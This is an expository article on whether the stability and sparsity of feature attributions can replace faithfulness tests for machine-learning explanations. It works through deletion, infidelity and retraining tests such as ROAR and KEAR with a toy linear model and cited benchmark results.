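# Can stability and sparsity replace faithfulness tests for explanations of machine-learning models?

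## What the proxies are supposed to replace

Feature attribution methods, or explainers, explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. For a given input, an explainer produces an attribution, which is a vector with one score per input feature, meant to show how much that feature contributed to the model's output. If a model turns down a loan application, the attribution might give a large score to the applicant's income and a small one to the length of their credit history. People mostly use explainers on models they cannot read directly, such as neural networks, so they need a way to tell whether an attribution is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model's output depends on.

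The usual way to test whether an attribution is faithful is to alter the input and query the model many times, or to retrain the model without the features the attribution ranks as important. Stability and sparsity can be measured without such a test. Stability is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly, and sparsity is how few features carry most of the score. It would be convenient if either could serve as a proxy for faithfulness, and some researchers expect a link. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust (that is, stable) interpretations should help uncover causally faithful ones.

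Every attribution involves a comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe most explainers as dividing up the difference f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model, x the input and x′ a reference input such as all zeros, the average of the data or a blurred copy of an image. The explainers differ in how they do the dividing:

- Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the model's output in that feature.
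- Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies by the distance travelled.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It treats features as players and averages what each one adds to the possible subsets of the others.
- LIME samples artificial points near the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs there.

These different assumptions give different answers. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four explainers on a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. SHAP gave the patient's body-mass index a negative score, and Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one. Such disagreement is not unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction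 was below 0.5.

### Faithfulness is not plausibility

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Clinicians need faithful explanations to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Lenders in the United States need them because the law requires creditors to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. If a lender takes those reasons from an unfaithful explanation, the notice it sends the applicant is false.

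Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating it from faithfulness, and they illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system. The system highlights random content words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the more convincing explanations and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

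Evaluations of faithfulness should therefore not rely on human judges or human-made answer keys. A person who could tell whether an attribution matched the model would not have needed the attribution, and an answer key encodes what the model ought to have used, which may differ from what it did use. For example, if an image classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an attribution that highlights the water is faithful even though it looks wrong to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that strict, all-or-nothing faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, and they ask for a graded notion instead.

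### Why there is no answer key

Researchers evaluate most machine-learning methods by comparing their output with known correct answers, but they have no such answers for explanations. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, describe this as a paradox, since people want explanations because they lack precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, yet need that knowledge to grade them. Synthetic data only partly helps. A researcher can build a dataset in which, for example, only the shape in the foreground determines the label, but a model trained on it may have learned to use something else. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield true labels for explanations.

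The same gap affects the tests themselves. We can check whether a faithfulness test is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results under similar conditions, but we cannot check in the same way whether it is valid, meaning that it measures faithfulness at all. The tests also disagree with each other. In an illustration by Hedström and colleagues, the plain gradient ranked first among three explainers under one faithfulness score and last under another. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three standard criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

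Outside of toy models, saying that a proxy such as stability tracks faithfulness can only mean that it tracks the result of a particular faithfulness test, and a different test might give a different result.

### What "unsupervised" does and does not mean

Stability and complexity scores are unsupervised, meaning that they require no labelled explanations. (A complexity score measures how widely an attribution spreads its mass over the features.) This gives them no advantage over faithfulness tests, which don't require labelled explanations either. A deletion test replaces features in order of attributed importance and records how the model's output changes. A retraining test removes the top-ranked features from the training data, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. The retraining test uses the dataset's ordinary class labels, but neither test requires anyone to specify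 the correct attribution.

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) rightly put faithfulness and stability together on the "machine side", where one can detect failures without supervision, and separate both from the "human side", which is whether the user finds the explanation satisfactory. Only the human side needs annotators, and they collected five annotations on each of 1,050 explanations to assess it.

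A faithfulness test checks whether removing a feature changes the model's output by the amount the attribution implies. Neither proxy does this. A complexity score uses only the attribution vector. A stability score compares the attribution with others that the same explainer produces at nearby inputs. Computing stability may take many calls to the model, because the explainer has to run again at each nearby input, but the score compares only the resulting attributions.

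Shanklin and colleagues build this requirement into their formal account of faithfulness criteria. A criterion compares the explained input with other inputs, and its assessment of each comparison must depend on the model's score for at least one of the two inputs. A complexity score plainly fails this condition. A stability score also fails it, on a natural reading, because it assesses the distance between two attributions. Neither is even a loose or noisy test of faithfulness. If either score carries information about faithfulness, some further fact must link them, and that fact needs its own argument or data.

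### A model with a known answer

Such arguments are easier to examine on a model where the right attribution is beyond dispute. Take

f(a, b, c, d) = 4a + 3b + 2c + d,

and explain its output at (1, 1, 1, 1) against a reference of all zeros. The output is 10 at the input and 0 at the reference, so there are 10 units to divide. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 4 whatever the other features are. For b the drop is 3, for c it is 2 and for d it is 1. The features do not interact, so removing several at once lowers the output by the sum of their separate drops. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all agree here, given that reference.

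Now consider four explainers for this model:

| Explainer | How it works | Attribution at (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gradient times input | (4, 3, 2, 1) |
| B | A's scores, with the feature labels reversed | (1, 2, 3, 4) |
| C | The same vector for every input | (0, 0, 0, 10) |
| D | The same vector for every input | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |

Only A is faithful. B has the same numbers as A but attaches them to the wrong features, so its ranking is backwards. C credits the whole output to the feature that matters least. D gives every feature the same score, although a matters four times as much as d. All four vectors sum to 10, so at this input they all pass a popular check that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output.

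Researchers often take the coefficients of a linear model as the true attribution. Rawal and colleagues object that the coefficients are the same for every input, while a local explanation should depend on the input. The objection is fair in general. At (0, 1, 1, 1) feature a contributes nothing relative to the reference, even though its coefficient is still 4, and the right attribution is (0, 3, 2, 1). At (1, 1, 1, 1) the coefficients and contributions coincide, so the objection makes no difference there. A more serious limit of the example is that nobody deploys C or D. It can show that a proposed link between a proxy and faithfulness does not hold in general, but not how often the link fails for explainers in real use.

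### How the three scores came to be reported together

The practice of reporting stability, faithfulness and complexity together owes a good deal to *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020). They proposed low sensitivity (that is, high stability), high faithfulness and low complexity as criteria for choosing an explainer, and justified each separately. For stability, they cited philosophers of science who want explanations to vary in proportion to changes in the thing explained. They wanted faithfulness because an explanation should capture what is relevant, and low complexity because humans cannot take in much at once. They noted that an attribution spread over every feature may be faithful and still too hard to use. They considered one criterion at a time, left the interaction between criteria to future work, and never claimed that one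 could replace another.

Software then made the grouping routine. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) introduced a Python toolkit that computes such scores in a line or two of code. At publication it had 27 metrics, including nine for faithfulness, four for robustness and three for complexity, with the rest in three other categories. The three other libraries in the paper's comparison had at most two metrics each, and none had a complexity metric. The toolkit groups metrics by logical similarity for convenience, not because of any finding about how the scores relate. *TsSHAP* (2023), which adapts attribution to time-series forecasts, already described faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity as well-adopted metrics. The practice continues in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), which reports all three. *NObSP* (2026) reports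 faithfulness correlation alongside sparseness for tabular data, but warns that no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods.

Inconsistent terminology probably made it easier to accept proxies for faithfulness. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the definitions in use and found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity, which is a common synonym for faithfulness. When two properties share a name, people can easily assume that measuring one measures the other. The case for sparsity still rests on its benefit to the reader, as it did for Bhatt and colleagues. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) justifies complexity metrics by the premise that sparser attributions reduce cognitive load. That is a good reason to want sparse attributions,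 but it has no bearing on whether they are faithful to the model.

### Three jobs for a substitute

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on its purpose, such as ranking explainers, flagging a single bad explanation, or certifying that an explanation is faithful. For all three, a positive correlation between the proxy and a faithfulness score on some dataset is weaker evidence than it seems.

A proxy used to pick the best explainer for a given model has to rank the explainers correctly, and a correlation across individual explanations does not guarantee this. Suppose that explainer P has stability 0.2 and faithfulness 0.5 on a hard input, and 0.6 and 0.9 on an easy one, with higher values better throughout. Explainer Q has stability 0.4 and faithfulness 0.4 on the hard input, and 0.8 and 0.8 on the easy one. Stability and faithfulness correlate at 0.76 over these four explanations, but only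 because both are higher on the easy input. Q is more stable than P on both inputs and less faithful on both, so choosing by stability would give the wrong explainer each time. Pooling datasets can mislead in the same way. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* found a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features in a dataset, and weak to moderate correlations with the number of features for sensitivity and faithfulness. Two scores could therefore move together across datasets just because both respond to the feature count.

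Flagging means catching individual explanations that a user should not see. Stradiotti and colleagues built a system that withholds a prediction when the estimated quality of its explanation falls below a threshold. Such a system should be judged by how many bad explanations it catches and how many good ones it throws out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful, and a rule flags the 100 least stable. If 30 of the flagged explanations are unfaithful, the rule does three times better than chance, and the correlation between being flagged and being unfaithful is about 0.22, which is highly statistically significant with 1,000 cases. But the rule still misses 70 of the 100 unfaithful explanations and flags 70 faithful ones. In their benchmark experiments, Stradiotti and colleagues labelled the least faithful tenth and the least stable tenth of explanations separately and counted an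 explanation as defective if it fell in either group, so they did not rely on a link between stability and faithfulness.

Certification is the most demanding of the three because a good proxy score must rule out a badly unfaithful attribution in every case, not just on average, for at least some stated class of models and explainers. A single counterexample within that class is enough to invalidate it. Jacovi and Goldberg examine the assumption that would justify an inference from stability: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this holds, an explainer that gives very different attributions for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. They note that the assumption is much less useful for proving an explainer faithful, since a proof would mean checking a very large number of cases or even the entire input space. Dasgupta, Frost and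 Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define direct measures of faithfulness and supply estimators with rates of convergence, so a user knows how fast the estimate's error shrinks as the sample grows. A stability or complexity score could certify faithfulness only if someone first proved that a good score limits how unfaithful the attribution can be.

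## Deletion and retraining tests, and how far they can be trusted

A check on a proxy is only as good as the faithfulness test behind it. The simplest test in common use is the deletion test:

1. Rank the input's features by attribution score, highest first.
2. Swap the top feature for a replacement value, such as zero, the dataset average or noise, and record the model's output.
3. Do the same to the next feature, leaving the earlier ones deleted, and continue until no features remain.
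4. Average the recorded outputs, including the output for the untouched input.

If the attribution puts the features that matter most at the top, the output falls early and the average is low.

For the linear model from before, f(a, b, c, d) = 4a + 3b + 2c + d at (1, 1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value, explainer A deletes a, b, c and d in that order. The output goes 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, which averages 4.0. B deletes them in reverse, which gives 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 and an average of 6.0. C deletes d first and has the other three tied. Averaging over the possible orders of those three gives 10, 9, 6, 3, 0, with an overall average of 5.6. D has all four tied, which amounts to deleting at random, and averages 5.0. No order of deletion can average below 4.0 or above 6.0, so the test correctly ranks A first, and it ranks B and C below random deletion.

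A popular variant, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop in output instead of the output itself, so A would get 6.0 and B 4.0. Both versions use only the order of the attribution scores, so an attribution of (100, 3, 2, 1) would do as well as A, although it overstates the effect of a by a factor of 25.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Two other tests take the size of the scores into account. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity, which compares the output change that an attribution predicts with the change that occurs. If φ is the attribution and I is a random perturbation subtracted from the input x, then

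infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where E is the average over perturbations. Zero is a perfect score. When the perturbation sets some features from 1 to 0, as in the linear model, φ·I is just the sum of those features' scores.

Faithfulness correlation, in the form that Bhatt and colleagues gave it, uses random subsets S of a fixed size:

faithfulness correlation = corr(sum of φ over S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced)).

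A value of 1 means that the summed scores rise and fall exactly in line with the output changes. These are the results for the four explainers, with infidelity computed by deleting one feature at a time:

| Explainer | Mean output under deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6.0 | 5 | −1 |
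| C | 5.6 | 27.5 | −0.77 |
| D | 5.0 | 1.25 | undefined |

All three tests rank A first, but they don't all order B and C the same way. C does slightly better than B on deletion and correlation but far worse on infidelity, because its scores imply a drop of 10 from deleting d when the real drop is 1. The correlation is undefined for D, whose summed scores never vary. Infidelity also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling A's scores to (8, 6, 4, 2) leaves the deletion result and the correlation unchanged but raises infidelity from 0 to 7.5, which is worse than B's infidelity even though B has the ranking backwards.

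Infidelity also depends heavily on the perturbations used, so choosing them partly determines which explainer scores best. Suppose we always delete all four features together instead of one at a time. Each of the four attributions sums to 10, and the output drops by 10, so all four explainers get a perfect score. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the perturbations are tiny changes to single features, the attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the plain gradient. They also prove that if the perturbations are deletions of subsets, weighted in a particular way, the attribution with the lowest infidelity, once multiplied by the input, is the Shapley value.

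### Unfamiliar inputs, and retraining as the cure

Unlike the linear model, a neural network can behave erratically on altered inputs. A photograph with half its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it for that reason alone, whichever pixels are grey.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They took ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of what a classifier needs, so the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like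 these.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain. For each explainer, they computed attributions for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained five new networks on each altered dataset and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. A better explainer should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

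Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a modified gradient) did worse than deleting pixels at random, on three datasets and at every level of deletion. They did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image; SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

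### What a retrained model can pick up

Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network differs from the one the explainer was meant to explain, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels mattered to the original. Unchanged accuracy is less reliable evidence that they didn't matter. Suppose a dataset contains a feature e that duplicates a, and the original model relies on a and ignores e. A faithful attribution ranks a at the top. When a is deleted, the retrained model uses e instead and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the explainer a worse score even though it was right about the original model. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of deletion, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the duplicates are deleted.

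They also use an artificial dataset to defend retraining. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label. They deleted features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began deleting the informative features.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because all 16 features share a noise term. A least-squares model will generally put weight on the 12 uninformative features, since they help it subtract that noise from the other four. So the original model does depend on them, which explains at least part of the fall in accuracy without retraining. The ranking is the worst possible one for the information in the data, which is what ROAR measures, but it is not so bad as a ranking of what the model uses.

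The shape or position of the deleted region can also reveal the correct label. For example, a classifier might decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, and the test paints it grey. The retrained classifier can then use the position of the grey patch to classify the image, so its accuracy doesn't drop and the explainer gets a bad score.

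Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this in terms of mutual information, written I(·;·), the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask showing which pixels are gone, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The test is supposed to measure only the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixel values reveal once the mask is known. The second term is what the mask reveals by itself. The third term offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask can be worked out from the altered image, as it can when every deleted pixel has the same colour.

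The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, with no pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. With masks from one explainer, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

To reduce this leak, Rong and colleagues fill each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. They tested the method by ranking eight explainers under two deletion orders, most important pixels first and least important first. With flat filling and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01, so the ranking depended entirely on the deletion order, which ought to matter little. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Results with and without retraining also agreed closely, with rank correlations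 of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining and named the resulting test ROAD (Remove and Debias). This is good evidence that the leak caused much of the inconsistency, but weaker evidence that the new rankings are correct, since two tests can agree because they share an error.

Cai and colleagues object to changing the filling at all. An attribution is relative to a reference value, and a test that replaces deleted features with some other value tests a different claim. Suppose the linear model's data has an average of 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b. Replacing a with its average lowers the output by 0.4, and replacing b with its average lowers it by 2.7. A deletion test that filled with averages would therefore give a better score for deleting b first, even though A is correct relative to zero.

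### Why ROAR scored standard explainers below random

In ROAR's tests of the standard explainers, Integrated Gradients appeared to find important pixels less well than chance, which is hard to believe even given its limitations. Cai and colleagues attribute this result mainly to negative scores. ROAR deletes pixels from the highest score downwards, so the pixels with the most negative scores survive longest. These are often highly informative, because a strongly negative score marks evidence for some other class.

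Suppose stripes are strong evidence for "tiger" and weak evidence for "cat", so they get positive scores in tiger pictures and negative scores in pictures of striped cats. ROAR deletes the stripes from the tigers and leaves them on the cats. Only cats have stripes in the altered dataset, so stripes become perfect evidence for "cat", and the retrained network will use them.

Even a feature that supports the right class can get a negative score. Classifiers usually convert raw class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, so the probability of each class also depends on the scores of the others. If the only two classes, "cat" and "tiger", both have raw scores of zero, each has probability 0.5. A feature that adds 0.5 to the score for "cat" and 2 to the score for "tiger" lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.18. The feature's attribution for that probability will correctly be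 negative, and ROAR will leave the feature in place.

Cai and colleagues propose two repairs. The smaller one ranks features by the magnitude of their scores, so that strongly negative features go early too. The larger one, KEAR (Keep and Retrain), turns the test around by keeping the top-ranked features and deleting the rest, so a good explainer should leave accuracy high. Here is how the two tests compare at 90% deletion on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of photographs. The figures are accuracies in per cent after retraining, averaged over five runs:

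| Dataset and test | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST, KEAR (higher is better) | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL10, ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL10, KEAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

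Every explainer does worse than random deletion on every dataset under ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues found, but better under KEAR, although the plain gradient's lead on STL10 is too small to be meaningful. Integrated Gradients does best on every dataset, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10. The oddest results are on MNIST, where a network retrained on only the tenth of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks lowest still classifies 97% of the digits correctly, compared with 99% for one retrained on the top tenth.

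Cai and colleagues also tried adjusting only the final layer of the original network, to answer the complaint that retraining tests a different model. This takes much less computation than full retraining, and it gave the same ranking of the three explainers on all three datasets.

Cai and colleagues judge the repaired tests largely by whether they agree with a ranking expected from theory, which puts Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above the plain gradient. This is somewhat circular, since a test chosen for agreeing with a theory can't then confirm it. But the repaired test did not always give the expected result. On Swin-T, an image classifier with a different architecture, Integrated Gradients did little better than random. With 90% of pixels deleted and the final layer adjusted, accuracy was 9.92%, compared with 8.01% for random deletion and 42.92% for a smoothed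 version of Integrated Gradients. Cai and colleagues take this as a real failure of the explainer and suggest that opposing effects may cancel. For example, when the function (x₁ − x₂)² is explained at (1, 1) relative to a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone changes the output.

Negative scores can't fully explain the original ROAR results either. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad never produce negative scores, so ROAR was already ranking their pixels by magnitude, which must have helped them. But when Hooker and colleagues squared the three plain explainers' scores without averaging, those explainers rose only from below random to slightly above it, still far below the two ensemble methods.

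Blur may account for some of the remaining gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives a small example on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one explainer's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two rivals whose maps were already smoother. Smoothing a finished map adds no information about the model, but it might average out errors and make the map more faithful. A better ROAR result doesn't show whether this happened or whether the test merely favors solid patches.

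### Why sound tests can still conflict

Better engineering could remove leaks and biases, but it would not make all the tests agree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified, because an attribution has no fixed meaning as a claim about the model's behaviour. We can read it as a prediction of how much the output will change when each feature changes, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the few that matter most. Each reading needs a different test, and an attribution can pass one and fail another.

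They support this with a small model with four interacting features. The output is 20 when all four are present, and deleting them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions using infidelity and two tests based only on the two top-ranked features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when those two are deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those two are kept, so lower is better.

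| Attribution | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one test, even though there is no noise or unfamiliar input and each test computes exactly what it is meant to. The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, yet keeping only its top two features gives an output of just 1. This couldn't happen in the linear model, because its features don't interact.

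Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for. Suppose a lender's model adds 4 to an applicant's risk score for having both a short credit history and high card use, but nothing for either alone. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving credit history and card use 2 each, so for an applicant with all four, a rejection notice with room for two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. But if the card-use figure was an error, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Splitting the joint effect makes sense if the notice is meant to share out responsibility for the decision, but it serves the applicant badly if the notice is meant to help them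 find mistakes.

Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their account because it changes the model as well as the input, but the account's reasoning seems to apply to ROAR too. ROAR tests whether the top-ranked features include everything useful for the task, while KEAR tests whether they include enough to do it well.

### What this means for a proxy's correlation

When a proxy correlates poorly with a faithfulness test, either of them could be at fault. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, and they deal with part of it through the idea of reliability, which is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than noise. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) applies the idea to faithfulness tests by treating each image as a rater who scores several explainers, then measuring how well the raters agree. Noise in either score weakens the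 correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the proxy).

If the true correlation between stability and faithfulness is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the faithfulness test and 0.9 for the stability score, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.36. With the same reliabilities, even a perfect proxy, with a true correlation of 1, would only reach 0.6. So a low observed correlation doesn't by itself refute a proxy.

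The results from Rong and colleagues give a rough idea of how severe this problem can be. If we treat their two deletion orders as two measurements of the same thing, flat filling has a reliability of about zero, so no proxy could correlate with it. The improved filling has a reliability of about 0.61, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as roughly 0.44. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the two orders might measure partly different things. For example, an explainer can be good at spotting irrelevant pixels but less good at ranking the important ones.

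The formula is not a valid excuse for every weak result, because it assumes that the errors in the two scores are random and unrelated, and several of the faults above produce errors that are neither. Blurring a map averages out small changes in it, which tends to make an explainer more stable. If ROAR also favours blurred maps, stability and ROAR results will rise together for a reason unrelated to faithfulness, and the observed correlation will be too high.

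*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that reliability does not guarantee validity. ROAR results vary little between training runs, but negative scores distort them every time. On MNIST, ROAR ranks the plain gradient first, SmoothGrad second and Integrated Gradients last, and KEAR reverses that order. A proxy that matched KEAR's ranking exactly would therefore have a rank correlation of −1 with ROAR's, which no correction for noise can fix.

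Rong and colleagues compared only eight explainers, which makes the results harder to interpret. With eight, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.36 would need about 30 explainers to meet that standard.

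## Stability under small input changes

Researchers measure stability with several scores, and whether stability can substitute for faithfulness depends partly on which score they use. In the definitions below, φ(x) is the attribution at input x, y is a nearby input, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of a vector.

- The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over nearby inputs y.
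- Max-sensitivity is the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x.
- Average sensitivity is the mean of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over a set of nearby inputs.
- Relative input stability is the largest value of ‖(φ(y) − φ(x)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(y − x) / x‖, where the inner divisions go feature by feature. It compares the percentage change in the attribution with the percentage change in the input.
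- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features at x that are still among the k highest at y.

Lower values mean more stability for every score except top-k overlap. Here are the results for the four explainers of the linear model 4a + 3b + 2c + d at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a radius of 0.1:

| Explainer | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Relative input stability | Top-2 overlap |
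|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (faithful) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| B (labels reversed) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| C (constant, all on d) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| D (constant, equal scores) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A's attribution is (4a, 3b, 2c, d), so it changes most when a changes by the full 0.1, which moves the score for a by 0.4. B has the same numbers under different labels, so its attribution moves by the same amount. The attributions from C and D never change. Average sensitivity uses four nearby inputs, each of which raises a single feature by 0.1. Relative input stability is undefined for C because it divides by scores of zero, and the overlaps for C and D assume a fixed rule for breaking ties. A is the only faithful explainer of the four, but it doesn't come out ahead on any of the scores.

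### What each score rewards

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) credits the first formal stability score to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who argued in 2018 that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Their score is the local Lipschitz estimate, restricted to nearby inputs that get the same predicted class. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because the Lipschitz ratio can be infinite. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so their gradient jumps at the boundary between two pieces. Inputs on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, so dividing the jump by the distance between them can give an arbitrarily large ratio. Max-sensitivity measures the jump itself, which is finite.

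An explainer can do well on max-sensitivity by giving small scores as well as by giving steady ones. Halving all of A's scores halves its max-sensitivity without changing which features it marks as important. Yeh and colleagues therefore scale every attribution to the same length before computing max-sensitivity. They also estimate the maximum from 50 random neighbours, which can underestimate the true value but never overestimate it. Average sensitivity is easier to estimate, but an explainer can do well on it even if its explanation changes completely when the input moves in one rare direction.

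Top-k overlap ignores the size of the scores and tends to be higher when there is a clear gap between the features just above and just below the cut-off. A's ranking can't change until the input moves by 0.2, the shortest distance at which 4a falls to the level of 3b. In photographs, where neighbouring pixels often have nearly equal scores, the overlap can fall sharply for trivial reasons. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, give an example in which a small change to a picture of a flower left an overlap of only 0.14 between the top 1,000 pixels before and after. When they counted pixels up to two positions apart horizontally and vertically as matching, the overlap rose to 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map's pixels were given this leeway. They also found that under the strict measure, random noise could look as damaging as a deliberate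 attack.

Kamath and colleagues' looser measure overstates stability on small images. On handwritten digits, allowing a shift of one pixel raised the overlap from around 40% to over 90%. Those images have only 784 pixels, and the measure compared the top 100. Three-by-three windows around 100 pixels could cover the entire image if the pixels were spread out, so at least some of the increase is automatic.

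Agarwal and colleagues propose two more versions of relative stability, which divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's behaviour instead of the change in the input. Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer, and relative output stability uses the change in the model's raw output scores. The aim is to avoid counting a change in the explanation as instability when the model's behaviour also changed. They tested seven explainers, including one that assigned scores at random, on three datasets about credit, bail and income, using 100 test inputs with 50 perturbed copies of each. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on both measures.

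Relative output stability can rate a faithful explainer as very unstable. If we change the linear model's input from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1.03, 1, 0.94, 1), the output stays at 10, because the gain from a cancels the loss from c. The correct attribution changes from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (4.12, 3, 1.88, 1). The score divides this small, correct change by the change in output, which is zero. In practice, Agarwal and colleagues substitute a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, so the score is very large and A looks extremely unstable.

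### The argument from instability

Using stability as a proxy for faithfulness assumes that a model processes similar inputs similarly, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg examine. If the assumption holds and an explainer gives very different attributions for two similar inputs, at least one of the attributions must be unfaithful.

One problem is that a model can treat two nearby inputs very differently. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel value of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06 it misclassified 85%, although the copies were still close to the original. When a model's output changes that easily, a faithful attribution has to change too.

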